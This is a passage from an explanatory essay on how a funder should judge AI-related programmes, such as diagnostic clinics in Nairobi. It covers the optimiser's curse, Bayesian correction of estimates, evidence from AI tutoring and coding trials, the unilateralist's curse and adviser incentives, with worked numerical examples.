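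This is a strong argument against paying to make general-purpose models more capable, even for medical reasons, but a much weaker one against using a model that already exists. A funder should therefore ask whether a project would improve a general-purpose model or only use one. The clinics mostly just use one, although their payments to the supplier still connect them to frontier AI.

That connection could also grow if the supplier withdraws its old model, because the clinics may then have to pay for a newer one that they don't need. The foundation could avoid this by sticking with an existing open-weight model that is good enough for diagnosis. Paying a company to release a more capable open-weight model would be riskier, because other people could remove its safeguards and nobody could recall the copies.

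## How far can the estimate of the benefit be trusted?

Every calculation about the clinics so far has assumed that they save 100 lives directly. A real funder would get that number from an analyst's forecast. Funders mostly support programmes with impressive forecasts, and those forecasts tend to be too high, even if every analyst is honest and competent.

### Why the best-looking programme disappoints

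The option that looks best has probably been overestimated, because an overestimate helps an option to look best. Smith and Winkler (2006) call this the **optimiser's curse** in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Suppose a funder compares three programmes that in fact save nobody. The analysts' estimates are right on average, but each has a typical error of 100 lives in either direction. The highest of the three estimates will then average about 85 lives. With 30 such programmes, it would average about 200, based on the paper's figure of about twice the typical error.

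The curse is weaker when some programmes really are much better than others, because the best one can then rank first without an error in its favour. Smith and Winkler (2007) found that this still held after they corrected a mistake in their simulations.

Their remedy is to combine the estimate with what the funder would have expected before seeing it. Suppose programmes similar to the clinics save 0 lives on average, because some do good and others do harm, with a standard deviation of 50. (The standard deviation measures spread. Here it means that about two thirds of such programmes fall between 50 lives lost and 50 saved.) The analyst's estimate is 100 lives, and its error has a standard deviation of 100. If both follow the usual bell curve, the correction works like this:

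1. Square both standard deviations, which gives 2,500 for the programmes and 10,000 for the error.
2. The estimate gets a weight of 2,500 ÷ (2,500 + 10,000) = 0.2, and the average of similar programmes gets the other 0.8.
3. The corrected estimate is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20 lives.

The programme now breaks even when *d*, its effect on the probability of the large harm, is 0.2 percentage points instead of 1. If the funder's best guess for *d* is 0.5 points, the programme now loses 30 lives overall instead of saving 50.

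| Typical error of the estimate, in lives | Corrected estimate, in lives | Highest acceptable *d*, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 6 | 0.06 |

The correction can also change which programme the funder should choose. A well-tested programme with an estimate of 40 lives and a typical error of 25 has a corrected value of 32 lives, more than the clinics' 20.

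The corrected estimate depends heavily on which programmes count as similar. If those programmes save 40 lives on average instead of none, the clinics' corrected estimate is 52. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that such corrections are sensitive to the starting assumptions, arguably more so when people have picked out results because they looked good. People could choose a comparison that suits their opinion of the clinics, such as successful vaccination campaigns if they like them or abandoned health apps if they don't. The funder should therefore choose the comparison before seeing the estimate.

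Correcting only the benefit would be unfair. A funder who reads about twenty possible harms and bases the decision on the most alarming one has probably picked an overestimate too. If the guess of 0.5 points for *d* is also given a weight of 0.2, and similar programmes leave the risk unchanged on average, the corrected *d* is 0.1 points. The clinics then save 20 − 10 = 10 lives overall. Researchers have evaluated many health programmes, but hardly anyone has measured how such programmes affect the risk of a catastrophe, so the correction to *d* is mostly guesswork.

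### The tutoring trial in Edo State

One of the most encouraging results for AI in poor countries comes from a 2024 trial in Edo State, Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank working paper, describes an after-school programme in which pupils of about 15 practised English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. The pupils worked in pairs, and teachers gave them a starting prompt and kept them on task. After six weeks, those offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. In English alone the gain was 0.24 standard deviations. They also scored 0.21 higher in their ordinary end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the programme had.

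Chance decided which of the volunteers got a place, so this is much better evidence than a comparison of keen pupils with everyone else. San Martin and Sajid (2025), who checked the paper for the World Bank, reran its code and reproduced every result. There are still reasons not to expect 0.31 elsewhere:

- The other pupils got nothing extra. The programme offered 18 hours of additional English practice with a teacher in the room, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the teachers' time explains it, since tutoring in large groups usually has little effect.
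- Many pupils never took the final test. It was completed by 422 of the 657 with a place (64%) and 337 of the 671 without one (50%). The gain remained positive when the team allowed for this, but its size is less certain.
- A third of the pupils offered places went to one school. Without that school, the gain falls to 0.16.

De Simone and colleagues report a median gain of 0.10 in education trials in low- and middle-income countries. If we assume that true gains vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same correction shrinks the 0.31 to about 0.24 and the 0.16 to about 0.13.

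The paper equates the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. This sounds enormous partly because a year of ordinary schooling adds only about 0.16 standard deviations on these figures. The paper also projects that a full year of the programme would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, assuming that later sessions help as much as earlier ones. By the same conversion, pupils would learn as much in that year as in 8 to 14 years of school, so a funder should not use the projection in a calculation.

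Later trials have found both similar and much smaller gains. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google and Fab AI report a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the classrooms used Google's chatbot in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, while the other classrooms kept to their usual lessons. Pupils in the chatbot classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. The chatbot replaced part of the normal lessons, so extra teaching time can't explain the result.

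Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, ran a two-year trial in 18 schools in Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in maths practised on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. They gained only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what would be expected, based on other research, from the same website without the tutor. Most pupils rarely used the tutor. The median pupil sent Khanmigo no messages on two thirds of the days they practised, and many of the messages pupils sent were one or two words long. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem with an AI reading platform. Nearly half the children left to use it on their own never did, although their schools had set aside time.

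The benefit also depends on what pupils use the AI for. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some of them with AI. Those who had used AI did better on a test without it, and part of the gain remained a week later. But the gain faded for students who had let the AI write for them.

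In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 British pupils, those tutored by Google's AI did at least as well as those with human tutors. However, an expert checked every message before the pupil saw it, and a school short of teachers could hardly arrange that. AI tutoring can clearly work, but a funder who used the Edo result to forecast the effect of a national programme would be assuming that pupils everywhere will have supervised sessions and use the tool.

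### Faster work and better results

An estimate can also be too high because it measures the wrong thing. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may use it privately.

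| What Demirer and colleagues measured | Increase with all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The study also found that more new apps appeared overall across four app marketplaces, but people did not use new apps any more than before in the first three months after launch. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users need longer to find the good ones.

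Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. Code and human effort are poor substitutes in their model, with an **elasticity of substitution** of 0.25. (At zero, more code would be useless without more human effort, and higher values mean that one can more easily replace the other.) In a simplified version with one stage, where both inputs matter equally and start at 1:

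output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because the people become the bottleneck.

This wasn't a randomised trial, and developers may adopt AI just as they are getting busier. The team tried to rule this out by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. A 30% increase in releases is still large, but anyone who measured only commits would have expected an increase six times as large.

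A similar gap may exist in the clinics. In Nairobi, clinicians with the AI tool made fewer diagnostic errors, but it is still unclear whether their patients did better. A patient with the right diagnosis still needs the right medicine. If the analyst assumed that every correctly diagnosed patient gets treated, but the clinics are out of the medicine 40% of the time, the programme would save about 60 lives instead of the estimated 100. Studying more patients won't correct this error unless researchers count recoveries and deaths instead of diagnoses.

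### When anyone can go ahead alone

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and became one of the country's worst pests. Many other people could have brought in rabbits and hadn't, but one person who thought it was a good idea was enough to cause the problem.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this as an example of the **unilateralist's curse**. When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens. This makes harmful actions too likely, even if everybody means well and nobody is biased.

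Suppose ten funders independently judge a project whose true value is below zero by exactly one standard error, the typical size of their mistakes.

1. A funder wrongly thinks the project is worthwhile if their error is more than one standard error too high. With bell-curve errors, the chance of this is about 16%.
2. The chance that a given funder correctly declines is therefore about 84%.
3. The chance that all ten decline is 0.84^10, or about 18%.
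4. So there is about an 82% chance that at least one of them goes ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The funders could share their evidence and arguments, though they may still disagree afterwards, and sharing the information is sometimes itself dangerous. If they can't talk, each could ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably, and require a higher estimate before acting. Suppose projects are worth 0 lives on average, and both their true values and the funders' errors have a standard deviation of 100 lives. A lone funder should then act on any estimate above zero. On Bostrom and colleagues' figures, each funder should act only on an estimate above 54 lives if there are two funders, and above 100 lives if there are four.

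Another remedy is to let the group decide, either through an existing institution or by a vote. In 1974, for example, American biologists stopped research that combined DNA from different organisms until they agreed on safety rules the following year. The table compares three rules for the ten funders and adds a good project whose true value is one standard error above zero.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the good project goes ahead |
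|---|---|---|
| Any funder can act alone | 82% | almost 100% |
| At least six must agree | 0.2% | 99% |
| All ten must agree | almost 0% | 18% |

If all ten funders must agree, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group blocks the good project 82% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A majority vote avoids both problems here, but only because the funders make independent mistakes. If they all relied on the same consultant's report, they would approve the harmful project 16% of the time and block the good one just as often under any of the rules.

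Groups have also resisted many actions that now seem admirable. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. They also suggest that earlier scholars may have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse would have helped by offsetting that deference. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has counted how many mavericks were wrong.

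A funder should worry more about the curse when many others could do the same thing and when nobody could undo it. It is a serious concern for releasing a powerful open-weight model, because one developer can do so alone and the release is irreversible. It matters less for the clinics, which need the health ministry's permission and can stop using the tool. But if nine other foundations have already turned the programme down, the funder should ask why. Refusals due to lack of money are not evidence about the programme's value, but if each foundation studied it and concluded that it would do harm, the funder's favourable estimate is probably a mistake.

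### Who made the estimate?

These corrections assume that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. That is less plausible when analysts gain from a particular answer. AI companies often help test their own products. Some researchers on the first Nairobi study work at OpenAI, and Google helped run the trial in Sierra Leone.

Google registered its analysis plan for the trial beforehand and paid an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and administer the tests. These precautions make it harder to adjust the results afterwards, but Google still helped to choose what to test and where. Google says these are the first results from a series of trials in several countries. If it published only the best-looking trials, readers would face the optimiser's curse again. Public registration helps because outsiders can notice when the results of a planned trial are never published.

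People can also gain from being too cautious. The drug lag suggests that an official is more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. Describing a danger as urgent may help campaigners raise money and safety researchers get grants. Their warnings may still be true, just as a product may work even though the company wants to sell it. It is hard to know how much such incentives distort anyone's judgement, because we can't see what the same person would have concluded without them.

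A funder can still ask how likely each adviser was to give the same answer if the truth were different. Suppose a tool is equally likely to be good or poor, and its supplier would praise 95% of good tools and 80% of poor ones. The supplier's praise raises the chance that the tool is good only from 50% to 54%. If an independent tester would praise 95% of good tools but only 20% of poor ones, the tester's praise raises that chance from 50% to 83%.

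With warnings too, advisers are most informative when they say something they had a reason not to say. Suppose 10% of tools are dangerous, and a nervous reviewer objects to 90% of the dangerous ones and 70% of the safe ones. An objection raises the chance that a tool is dangerous only to 12.5%, but an approval lowers it to under 4%.

Splitting the difference between one optimist's estimate and one pessimist's rewards whoever exaggerates more. The funder would do better to pay assessors the same amount whatever they find, and to ask both sides for predictions that it can check. If the supplier predicts 30 fewer deaths in the first year and the clinics record 10 fewer than similar clinics without the tool, the funder has some idea how far to discount the supplier's next forecast. Nobody can check a prediction about the distant effects of frontier AI so soon, so exaggeration in either direction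 may go uncorrected for decades.
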